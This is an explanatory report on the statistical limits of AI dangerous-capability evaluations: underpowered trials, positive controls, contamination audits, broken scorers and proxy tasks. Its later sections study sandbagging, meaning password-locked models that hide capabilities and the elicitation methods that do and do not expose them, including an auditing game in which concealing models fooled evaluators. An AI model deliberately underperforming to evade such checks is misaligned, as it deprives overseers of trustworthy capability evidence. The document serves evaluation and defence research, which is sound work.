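### A biology trial that could have missed a doubling

The 153-participant laboratory trial that CSIS cited had a negative result, but it also had too little statistical power. Power is a study's chance of finding a statistically significant effect if there is a real one of a given size.

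In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to work on tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing three of these tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

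Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without, and their sample would have had 90% power to detect that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder. If the models had really doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, groups of 76 and 77 would have given only about a 29% chance of a significant result with the statistical test they used. Their own calculation gives 36% power for a doubling of the odds, and they describe the trial as underpowered.

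A statistical analysis done after the trial combined the results of all five laboratory tasks. It estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models modestly reducing the chance of success, having no effect on it, or doubling it.

The combined estimate uses much more of the data, but Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after finding that few people had completed the tasks. The estimate is also for success on a typical task, not for completing the whole sequence.

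Partial progress was informative here too. Participants with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues monitored. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. These results suggest that the models helped people get started and get further, which would have been hard to detect from the nine complete successes in the whole trial. However, getting further doesn't mean that a person would finish, which they would have to do to produce a virus.

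*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends equivalence testing for results like this. Researchers decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, and claim safety only if the data rule out effects that large or larger. The combined estimate would fail the test if that threshold were 1.5 times, because its interval extends to 2.62, but it would be fairly reassuring if the threshold were three times.

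The framework also recommends 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with that power would take about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Eight weeks of laboratory work for almost 900 people would be very expensive, so future trials might do better with somewhat easier tasks or measures of partial progress chosen in advance.

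### Why 30 runs on each of 10 tasks are not 300 trials

Running the same AI test again is much cheaper than recruiting another person. An evaluator might therefore run a model 30 times on each of ten hacking tasks, see 300 failures, and conclude that the model's success rate is below 1%.

That conclusion would be right if the 300 runs were independent, but results on the same task are correlated. If a task depends on unusual software the model has never encountered, the model will probably fail all 30 times. In the extreme case, where the model always succeeds or always fails on a given task, the last 29 runs of each task add no information. The evaluator then has only ten trials, and ten failures rule out only success rates of 25.9% and above.

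The intra-cluster correlation ρ measures how similar results are within a group. Here it is 0 if runs on the same task are no more alike than runs on different tasks, and 1 if they always agree. Most cases lie in between. With m runs per task, a common correction divides the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to estimate the equivalent number of independent runs.

| Correlation between runs on a task | Effective number of trials | Success rates ruled out after 300 failures |
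|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% and above |
| 0.1 | 77 | about 4% and above |
| 0.5 | 19 | about 14% and above |
| 1 | 10 | 26% and above |

Kaur warns that using this effective number in the formula for independent trials gives only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that accounts for the correlation directly. But the approximation is good enough to show that even a small correlation matters, since a ρ of 0.1 reduces the effective sample to about a quarter of its apparent size.

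Whether this is a problem depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a paper from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider set they are meant to represent. If only these ten tasks mattered, 30 runs on each would be quite informative. But attackers will choose other targets, so the wider set usually matters more for dangerous capabilities, and estimates for it have to allow for which tasks the evaluators happened to pick. Running ten new tasks 15 times each would usually reveal more about the wider set than another 15 runs on each of the original ten.

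The same caution applies to AISI's results. Ten runs on The Last Ones provide information about only one network, and so would any further runs. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, studies when results from a limited set of tests can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. In one setting, the amount of data needed depends on how widely the environments differ.

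Trials in expert red teaming are easy to miscount for a similar reason. Each prompt depends on the last answer, so Kaur counts a specialist's whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains 100 prompts. For a second trial, evaluators would have to start again with a different specialist who hadn't seen the earlier attempts.

A single campaign can still provide strong evidence. In one of Kaur's made-up examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Evaluators would need about 4,400 failed attempts with fixed prompts to get the same evidence, if those prompts draw a harmful answer from a dangerous model once in 1,000 attempts and from an acceptable one half as often. Better elicitation can therefore improve an evaluation more than thousands of extra attempts, but evaluators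 can't establish a campaign's 90% success rate by counting its failures on a model that may not have the capability.

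## Testing the evaluation on systems known to have the capability

Evaluators can estimate how often an evaluation detects a capability by running it on systems known to have the capability, called positive controls. Medical laboratories routinely use positive controls, and their procedure is a useful example for AI evaluations.

### How a laboratory finds its detection limit

*Detection, quantitation, and genotyping of human papillomavirus circulating tumor DNA* describes a blood test for viral DNA from tumours. To find out how little DNA the test could detect, researchers added known amounts to plasma that contained none, starting at 100 fragments per millilitre and repeatedly halving the concentration. They ran the test six times at each level. They took the lowest concentration at which all six runs were positive as the limit of detection, then checked it on 20 more samples.

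Laboratories also test blanks, which are samples without the substance. The limit of blank is the highest reading that a blank is likely to give, according to the guideline that *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool* follows. The usual formulas are:

limit of blank = average blank reading + 1.645 × standard deviation of the blanks

limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × standard deviation of the weak samples

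Suppose blanks average 10 units with a standard deviation of 2, and weak samples have a standard deviation of 3. The limit of blank is then about 13.3 and the limit of detection about 18.2. If the readings follow a normal distribution, 5% of blanks will read above 13.3, and 5% of samples at the limit of detection will read below 13.3.

Some laboratories skip the weak samples and calculate a detection limit from blanks alone. *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics* warns that this often gives limits too optimistic to reproduce in daily work. Similarly, an AI evaluator who has only tested models without the capability can estimate how often the evaluation raises a false alarm, but not how often it would detect the capability.

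### What can serve as a control for an AI evaluation

Some AI researchers already use positive controls for capabilities that aren't dangerous. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests whether language models can report on changes that researchers make to their internal computation. None of eight models did better than the sham control, but a model trained to report such changes produced a strong signal, which suggests that the test can detect the ability. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) similarly found that no language model passed its tests of similarity to brain activity, while artificial data with a known signal did.

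For a dangerous capability, human experts are the most obvious control. If professional hackers can complete the tasks in a cyber evaluation, the tasks are possible and the scorer accepts at least some good work. Their success doesn't show that the evaluators' prompts and software would bring out the same skill in a model. The experts also have to work under the same conditions as the model. In an essay discussed below, Luca Righetti notes that a start-up's test of laboratory troubleshooting let people use tools that it didn't give the models.

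Running the evaluation on a stronger model tests the tasks, scaffold and scoring together. For example, Mythos Preview eventually completed the attack on AISI's Cooling Tower network, which showed that an AI model could do it. If AISI used the same set-up throughout, a fault in the network can't explain why earlier models failed. But an easy pass reveals little about the detection limit, which is the lowest level of capability the evaluation can detect.

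Evaluators can estimate how weak a capability the evaluation can detect by fine-tuning copies of the model with increasing amounts of training on the skill, or by testing checkpoints saved during one training run. They would measure each version's skill separately, then find the least skilled version in which the evaluation detects the capability. Researchers can also hide a capability in a model, for instance behind a password, to test whether an evaluation still detects it.

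Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, checked a test of emotional support against a known order of model capability. They also tried it on artificial cases with known properties, where its rankings matched 13 of 16 predictions. Checks like these are good evidence that a test can rank models, but a test that ranks them correctly can still have a threshold that is too high.

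Testing an evaluation on a handful of systems known to have the capability can't establish that its detection rate is high. If it detects the capability in all five systems it is tried on, we can be 95% confident only that its detection rate is above about 55%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is above 95% takes 59 detections without a miss. Both figures assume that the systems are independent, which checkpoints from a single training run are not.

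A test that works on one model may not work on another. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, the trained control had worked, but the test gave no result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one benchmark because the software couldn't parse any of the model's answers.

Few developers or government institutes seem to publish positive controls for dangerous capabilities, though some may run them privately. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi complain more broadly that current practice easily produces evidence that a model can do something, but rarely rigorous evidence that it can't.

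### Planted effects in a benchmark audit

*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) gives an unusually full account of what its test could have missed. The test checks benchmarks for contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test questions during training. It compares a model's accuracy on the public wording of each question with its accuracy on two private rewrites that keep the same facts and answer. A model that has memorised the public wording should score higher on it than on the rewrites.

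Five models were each audited on 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. None of the ten audits supported a claim of contamination.

To see whether the audits would have detected an advantage on the public wording, Opoku and Banahene planted one in the data. They repeatedly resampled the real results, chose some questions on which the model had done equally well on every version, and changed those results so that the model was right only on the public wording. They didn't retrain any models, so the detection rates below come from simulated GSM8K audits.

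| Planted advantage | Primary interval, 200 questions | Stricter rule, 200 questions and 60 controls | Stricter rule, 800 questions and 200 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 53% | 0% | 6% |
| 10 points | 96% | 5% | 58% |
| 20 points | 100% | 58% | 100% |

The primary interval is a range of plausible values for the gap between the public wording and the rewrites. An advantage counts as detected if the whole range is above zero. But a gap can also appear because the rewrites happen to be harder, so the stricter rule subtracts the gap on private control questions that no model could have seen. It allows a further two points in case those questions differ from the benchmark.

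The rule is a weak detector because the uncertainties add up. Suppose the gap is 10 points, give or take 5, and the gap on the private questions is 0, give or take 10. With the two-point allowance, the advantage due to contamination could be from −7 to 27 points, a margin of 17 points either way. That range includes zero, so the result is inconclusive. In the real audits the margin also averaged about 17 points, mostly because there were few private questions.

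The stricter rule does prevent false alarms, flagging at most 0.4% of audits when Opoku and Banahene planted nothing. But if an auditor reported that a model had passed the rule and left out the 5%, readers would be far too confident that the model was clean.

### When the planted effect is unlike the real one

The simulation assumed that training on a question improves a model's accuracy only on that exact wording. Opoku and Banahene then tested this with real contamination. They fine-tuned four small models on the public wording of 100 GSM8K questions, with four training runs per model. Accuracy on those questions rose by 25 points compared with questions left out of the fine-tuning, and accuracy on rewrites that were also left out rose by 19 points.

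The audit can detect only the difference, about 6 points. Opoku and Banahene estimate that it missed 76% of the benefit, with an interval from 50% to 113%. For one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, the gain was larger on the rewrites than on the leaked wording, so the difference had the wrong sign. The 96% detection rate was right for the effect they had planted but much too high for this kind of contamination.

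Dangerous-capability evaluators could easily make the same mistake. If they insert a few successful transcripts into a set of failures, they can check whether the scorer and the statistics detect them, but they won't learn whether their prompts would have led a capable model to produce those transcripts.

A control can also lack the property it is supposed to have. When Opoku and Banahene first tried to contaminate a model on ARC, its accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. They had trained it on answers such as "Answer: A", but the scorer measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each option. The model learned to favour whichever option came first. The error measure fell during training, which is usually a sign of success, but they caught the problem because they had decided beforehand how much accuracy had to rise for the study to count.

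After the training format changed, accuracy rose by 49 points on the leaked questions and 51 points on the rewrites. The audit would still have found nothing, because the rewrites kept the original answer options and the model had memorised the answers.

If a model fine-tuned to hack fails a cyber evaluation, evaluators need to know whether the evaluation missed the skill or the training didn't work. To find out, they could have the model attack a different test network and ask experts to check how it did so.

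### When the scorer rejects correct work

A capable model can try its best and still fail because the scorer is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI used the benchmark to track software abilities as part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds.

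OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

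One task was to write a tool that reads Python type hints. The hidden tests tried to import a function called get_annotation, but that name did not appear in the task description. A programmer who solved the problem but gave the function a different name would fail.

Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so this maximum may partly explain a slowdown that looked like a limit on the models. An evaluator who had set a danger threshold at 85% could have got a negative result from any model, however capable.

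Running correct solutions through the scorer would reveal such faults, but only if the solutions differ from one another. The hidden tests came from the same code change as the official solution, so the official solution should pass even when the tests are unfair. A better check is to have several programmers solve each task independently, without seeing the tests, and investigate whenever the scorer rejects work that other experts accept.

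OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later retracted that advice after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were also broken. Some of the faults could raise scores instead of lowering them, because the tests let incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI notes that such faults are now easier to find because AI models can inspect tests and failed attempts on a large scale.

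### Whether the dangerous task requires the proxy skill

Even with perfect scoring, a negative result counts as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if anyone who could do the dangerous task would also pass the proxy test. Barnett and Thiergart set this condition.

In the SWE-bench audit, the hidden tests for one task required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description didn't clearly ask for and a programmer would have had little chance of guessing. GPT-5.2 passed, and its reasoning included information from the software's release notes about when the parameter was added. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Showing that GPT-5.2 was bad at guessing unstated requirements would therefore not have shown that it couldn't pass these tasks.

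*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) discusses tests of whether a model can find software vulnerabilities. A model may be able to exploit a vulnerability that it remembers from training or looks up online, even if it can't discover a new one. So a model that fails a test of discovery may still be able to attack systems with known vulnerabilities. Evaluators can turn off internet access to isolate the skill of discovery, but real attackers usually have internet access.

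Gekker and colleagues recommend testing skills that are bottlenecks for a particular attacker. In their example, the attacker is a software developer employed at a power plant or similar site. This person already works there, so gathering information about the site from outside isn't a bottleneck, and a model that is very bad at that task could still help with the attack.

Evaluators can partly test whether passing a proxy is necessary for the dangerous task by giving the proxy to people who can do that task. Suppose they recruit 40 professionals who have broken into well-defended networks with permission, and six fail the proxy. Passing it is then not necessary, and the proxy would miss 15% of this group. Checking whether people who pass the proxy can also break into networks would measure false alarms instead.

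Testing a proxy task on human experts covers only the methods that people use. Even if every expert passes the proxy, an AI model that can read millions of lines of code or try thousands of approaches at once might fail it and still have the dangerous capability.

### Easy tests and hard tests

A test that nearly every dangerous model would pass has to be fairly easy, so many harmless models will pass it too. A realistic test that only dangerous models pass may be so hard that some dangerous models fail it. The table compares two invented tests, assuming a 20% probability, before testing, that the model has the capability.

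| Test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Probability after a negative result | Probability after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy proxy | 99% | 60% | 0.6% | 29% |
| Hard, realistic test | 40% | 1% | 13% | 91% |

Failing the easy test is strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability, but passing it is only weak evidence that the model has it. With the hard test, passing is strong evidence of the capability and failing is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Evaluators can start with the easy test and stop if the model fails, which saves a good deal of money while models are weak.

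Righetti (2024), in the blog essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, worried that a model could become dangerous before any test is convincing enough to justify expensive precautions. If a model passes a virology quiz, sceptics can say that making a virus takes more than knowledge. If it also passes a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, they can say that a beginner wouldn't know what to ask. Developers then make the tests a little harder each time.

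Righetti proposed starting from a test that would change people's minds. Non-experts would each get $50,000, a basic laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have AI mentors, and the other half would have only the internet. They would have to find the protocol, buy the equipment and learn the manual skills themselves.

The 153-person trial that found no significant effect was a smaller version of this idea. METR (2026) published a personal account by one of the people who ran it. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which developers launched four new frontier models. By then, the easy tests had already lost much of their value. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so developers could no longer cite below-expert scores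 as evidence of safety.

The result surprised many experts and led some to lower their estimates of the risk, which seems reasonable. But a hard test like this measures both what a model can do and how well people use it. About 40% of the participants never uploaded an image, though showing the model a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. According to the account, outside developers may also take months to build tools that make a model more useful.

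A third group in the trial, tutored by a human expert, would have been a good positive control. If the tutor had raised the success rate substantially, the language models' failure to do so would be more informative. If even the tutor had made no visible difference, the trial probably couldn't have detected a very capable model either.

Right now, hard tests are more worth building for capabilities that models may already have, because models pass the easy ones. An easy proxy is still useful for capabilities that seem far off, as long as the dangerous task requires the skill that the proxy tests.

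### Capabilities that no system has yet

A laboratory can start with a strong sample and dilute it. Evaluators often have only models with weaker capabilities, because the capability they fear most may not exist in any model. Anthropic, for instance, would need a model with the CB-2 ability to help with novel weapons to measure how often its experts would recognise that ability.

Training such a model would create the danger the evaluation is meant to prevent. Somebody could steal the model. Barnett and Thiergart also note that developers already accept that some systems may be unsafe even to create, including those that could break out of containment.

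Evaluators can use harmless substitutes, such as a model that is very good at designing protein shells for gene therapy as a control for a test of biological design. This would show whether the tasks and scoring can detect real scientific skill, but not whether a model would use that skill when asked about weapons, because safety training may make it refuse those requests while answering harmless ones. Righetti suggests that a trusted team working with law enforcement could handle especially dangerous steps in a trial. That would make a realistic test safer to run, but evaluators would still need a system or person with the full capability to check the test on.

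Evaluations for novel weapons are particularly hard to test this way because even human controls are scarce. In its account of the laboratory trial, METR points out that expert teams are harder to recruit than beginners, and that success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure.

Evaluators who have to rely on substitutes can report how much their conclusions depend on them. Opoku and Banahene report their conclusions under several assumptions about how far their private questions differ from the benchmark. In a simulation where the true difference was five points but they assumed none, intervals meant to contain the right answer 95% of the time did so only 44.5% of the time.

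An evaluator could do the same with a detection rate. In the earlier example, with a 20% prior probability and a 5% false-alarm rate, a negative result left a 2.6% probability of the capability at a detection rate of 90%. If the evaluation detects 90% of the available controls but only 70% of models like this one, that probability rises to 7.3%. Nobody can measure the detection rate for models like this one until one with the capability exists, but a decision-maker can work out how far the rate would have to fall to make the release unacceptable.

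## Tests with models whose capabilities have been hidden

To test whether an evaluation would detect a capability in a model that holds back, researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known property so that others can try to detect it. A positive control that openly uses its capability can't test this. Researchers usually use password-locked models, which they train to perform poorly unless the input contains a password.

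### How a password-locked model works

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a capable model on good answers to prompts that contained a password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts that didn't. The trained model performed well with the password and about as badly as the weaker model without it.

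The next step is to test the model both ways. The score with the password shows how much the model can do, and the score without it shows what an unsuspecting evaluator would see. Someone then tries to raise the second score without using the password. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, measure success as the share of the gap that the attempt closes:

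recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

Suppose a password-locked model scores 20% without the password and 80% with it. An elicitation method that raises the locked score to 65% has recovered 75% of the gap. Recovery can go above 100% if the method also teaches the model something new.

When fine-tuning improves an ordinary model, researchers often can't tell whether the training revealed a capability or taught it. With a password-locked model, they know beforehand that the capability is there. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has a capability if it shows it in response to some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively supply the capability itself. A password clearly qualifies because it contains no information about the task.

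An argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability assumes, among other things, that the evaluators' elicitation would have brought the capability out. Tests with models whose capabilities have been hidden can check only that assumption. They can't show whether the proxy task represents the real danger or whether the scorer gives credit for good work.

### How many good examples it takes

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about seven billion parameters on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct demonstrations, mostly from GPT-4 or an answer key.

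On tasks that call for a long answer, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest the difference arises because a full written solution carries more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. The explanations of faulty code also improved quickly, but they never became as good as those the model gave with the password, probably because it couldn't imitate the demonstrations well.

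Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others. In mathematics, demonstrations from one branch or one difficulty level worked as well as demonstrations from the whole set. A model locked on both programming and mathematics improved at both after training on either. This often happened even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. On multiple-choice questions, the transfer varied by subject.

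These results were encouraging because evaluators may have good demonstrations for only some of the tasks they care about. However, demonstrations from a subject that the locking had not covered were not very effective, even though the model's poor performance had spread to that subject.

### When nobody can supply good examples

Good demonstrations are hardest to find for the most worrying capabilities. Worked examples of designing a novel weapon, the ability behind Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, are hard for anyone to write, and few people should write them.

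One substitute is to fine-tune on answers from a weaker model. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an older model that makes many mistakes. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B, perhaps because they couldn't reproduce all its errors, but often well short of what they could do with the password. More demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that this weakens an evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic tried to elicit weapons and cyber capabilities by fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If Claude 3 had hidden capabilities, the earlier model's demonstrations might have been too weak to elicit them.

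Another substitute is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. This requires some way to recognise a good answer, but nobody has to write one. In one version, the locked model answered 640 problems in each of 50 rounds, and Greenblatt and colleagues trained it on the best 64 answers from each round, choosing at random among ties.

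The starting level matters so much because it determines how many correct answers the training set contains. If the locked model gets 10% of the problems right, it produces about 64 correct answers in a round, enough to fill the training set. At 1%, it produces about six, and wrong answers fill the other 58 places. At 0.01%, it has only a 6% chance of producing even one correct answer in a round, so there is usually nothing to learn from.

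Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming and code-explanation ability. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak mathematician and rarely produced a good solution. It had no effect on a model that outputs random text.

The two substitutes work better together. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on demonstrations of middling quality and then using reinforcement learning often reached high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. Ryd and colleagues (2026) have since used the same sequence to elicit capabilities, according to Tan and colleagues. The combination makes sense because even weak demonstrations may get the model to solve a few problems, and reinforcement learning can then build on those. It still requires a reliable way to judge the answers. A program can check whether a cyberattack worked, but judging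 a new biological design may take months in a laboratory.

### One method, different hiding places

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods for eliciting hidden capabilities from models. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the study found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover them but steering the model's activations could not, and that only fine-tuning worked on programming. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

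Le and colleagues thought that steering had failed because of how people applied it. Steering normally adds a fixed amount to a model's activations along some direction. They instead recorded the activations' value along that direction when the model answered honestly, then set the locked model's activations to that value. In one small model, the locked value was −28 and the honest value was +68. As they raised the value from one to the other, accuracy stayed low until about three fifths of the way, then rose steeply. An evaluator who had stopped halfway would have seen almost no improvement and might have concluded that the model lacked the capability.

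They compared methods on eleven password-locked models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, using multiple-choice science questions.

| Method | Average recovery, lowest to highest of the eleven models |
|---|---|
| Setting activations to their honest value | 94% to 101% |
| Fine-tuning | 90% to 103% |
| Setting activations to zero | 6% to 101% |
| Adding random noise | 0% to 3% |

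Setting activations to their honest value recovered 94% and 99% of the gap on two of the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, and 44% on a third. So the earlier conclusion about steering was too broad, at least for multiple-choice questions.

The method still depends on the password. It needs a few recordings of the model answering honestly, and these experiments used the password to get them. Without the password, recovery fell to about 28%. Le and colleagues acknowledge that getting a trustworthy example of honest behaviour is the hard part, and that every elicitation method has this problem.

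The recordings could come from a harmless task. Those made on school science questions recovered about 90% of the hidden performance on questions about hazardous biology. But they had to come from a model that was underperforming for the same reason. A direction taken from a model prompted to underperform recovered about 0% of the hidden performance when used on a model trained to underperform.

Hofstätter and colleagues had also made harder test cases with circuit breaking, which retrains a model so that its internal representations move away from their normal values. Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken model, and every method they tried on it, including fine-tuning, recovered 19% or less. On the model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, recovery appeared to be 89% when scoring used only the answer letter the model favoured. When the model had to write freely, much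 of the text was incoherent, and Le and colleagues put the genuine recovery at 35%. Scoring only the letter can therefore make elicitation seem far more successful than it is.

Tan and colleagues, from the same group, later tried changing the activations at a single layer. This recovered the capability in 28 of 33 runs on models that were underperforming because of prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but it failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models. They got the circuit-broken models to perform by copying in the internal traces that a password leaves. The exact wording of the password mattered surprisingly little, but the method needs some text to which the model responds honestly.

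Adding random noise had almost no effect on Le and colleagues' eleven models, though the method had looked promising. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposed making small random changes to a model's weights. These changes usually make a model worse, but if it is underperforming on purpose, they may disrupt whatever is holding it back before they ruin the underlying skill, and its score goes up. A small reproduction, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, found this effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter model prompted to fail at arithmetic, but only for some random draws of the noise.

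*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) also found that the effect depends on why the model underperforms. When models were prompted to underperform, noise typically about doubled their scores. For two models trained to underperform, the best noisy score averaged 9% above the normal score on tasks where they were holding back and 4% above it on tasks where they weren't. The difference was too small and too variable to identify sandbagging.

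An evaluator could therefore measure a very high detection rate for noise injection on prompted models and then miss nearly every password-locked model. Nobody knows beforehand which kind of concealment, if any, to expect in a new model.

### An auditing game with five models

In most of this research, the people trying to elicit the hidden capability know which models are locked. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested how well evaluators do without that knowledge. In their game, a red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks.

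Under the rules, a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task when given its password. The difference had to be statistically significant, and the password couldn't contain any help with the task. A benign model couldn't score more than five points below the model it was made from. Taylor and colleagues say they needed this limit on benign models because there is no reliable way to verify that a model has really lost a capability. If a benign model had become much worse, nobody could have ruled out that it still had the skill and would show it under untested conditions.

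To win, the blue team had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%, and support these estimates with evidence that a referee could follow. It could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model known to be benign, but not with the other four models being tested. The tasks included common-sense reasoning, programming, graduate-level science questions, hacking challenges and noughts and crosses.

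The blue team first played a practice round with simpler models. In 40 person-hours, it caught one of two sandbagging models, grew moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three benign ones. The red team then made the final game considerably harder. It trained its sandbagging models to make the mistakes a weaker model would ordinarily make, and gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or using many double negatives.

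In the first phase of the final game, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the team's overall probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
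| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% | No, in either phase |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% | Only with training |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% | Only with training |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% | Only without training |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% | No, in either phase |

The team judged one of the five models correctly without training and two with it. It would have got three right by calling all five benign. The percentages probably exaggerate the team's confidence, since the rules rewarded figures above 90%, but after the first phase the team wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar."

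Suspicious material appeared often in the benign models' transcripts but not in Cedar's. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as suspicious because it was almost exactly half. Yew was a copy of the benign comparison model, padded to look larger. The team expected a model of that apparent size to be more capable, so they took Yew's ordinary mistakes as a sign of concealment.

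Prompting misled the team even more. The team tried sixteen system prompts, as well as standard methods such as adding solved examples, expecting a sandbagging model to improve more than a benign one. But Cedar improved less than two benign models did. Some prompts unrelated to the task also raised benign models' scores, and different models responded to different prompts, so the comparison model was little help in judging what was normal.

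The most promising evidence in the first phase came from linear probes, simple classifiers that the team trained on models' activations to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave Cedar clearly raised scores across many tasks, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the team never trusted them enough to rely on them. As a kind of positive control, the team told each model to sandbag and checked that the probe's score rose. On Oak it didn't, so the team rightly ignored that probe.

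### Recovering a capability and detecting concealment

Training finally exposed Cedar. For each task, the blue team took one transcript in which a stronger Claude model had solved a problem, trained the suspect model on that transcript many times, and kept the version that improved most. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password, with the largest gains on the tasks where it had been holding back the most.

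The team ran out of time before it could do the same for Oak on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game ended and found a gain of about 35 points, which they think would have persuaded the team. A single correct demonstration of the task therefore restored full performance in both sandbagging models.

The same treatment also improved models that weren't hiding anything. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the team kept believing it was sandbagging. The comparison model gained 10 points on one group of reasoning tasks. Most models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

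If the team had flagged every model that gained at least 10 points, it would have caught Cedar and Oak, but also the two benign models, Baobab and the comparison model. A limit of 20 points would have cleared both benign models on those tasks, but also any sandbagging model that gained 15. The size of the gain is also a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking challenges by only 13 points, so training added far more than Oak had been hiding.

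A developer worried about misuse often doesn't need to know whether a model is concealing a capability, since an attacker who trained the model would get the same performance either way. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers routinely train models on demonstrations of the evaluation task, which addresses both sandbagging and weak elicitation. In Redwood Research's terms, this works well for bounding what people could do with the model, but it can overstate what the model would do by itself.

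Concealment still matters because it affects how far a developer can trust the model's other behavior. If one evaluation shows that a model has been hiding a skill, its negative results on other evaluations deserve much less weight, including those on tasks for which no demonstrations are available for training.

Oak sandbagged only on the hacking challenges, and training it on reasoning or programming tasks made no difference there. The blue team took the lack of improvement as a reason to think Oak was benign, which is why it got Oak wrong in the second phase after getting it right in the first. Cedar sandbagged almost everywhere, and training it on a single science transcript raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points. The easy transfer that Greenblatt and colleagues had found therefore occurred in the model that sandbagged broadly but not in the one that sandbagged selectively.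 An evaluator who can train only on harmless tasks before testing a dangerous one would miss sandbagging like Oak's.

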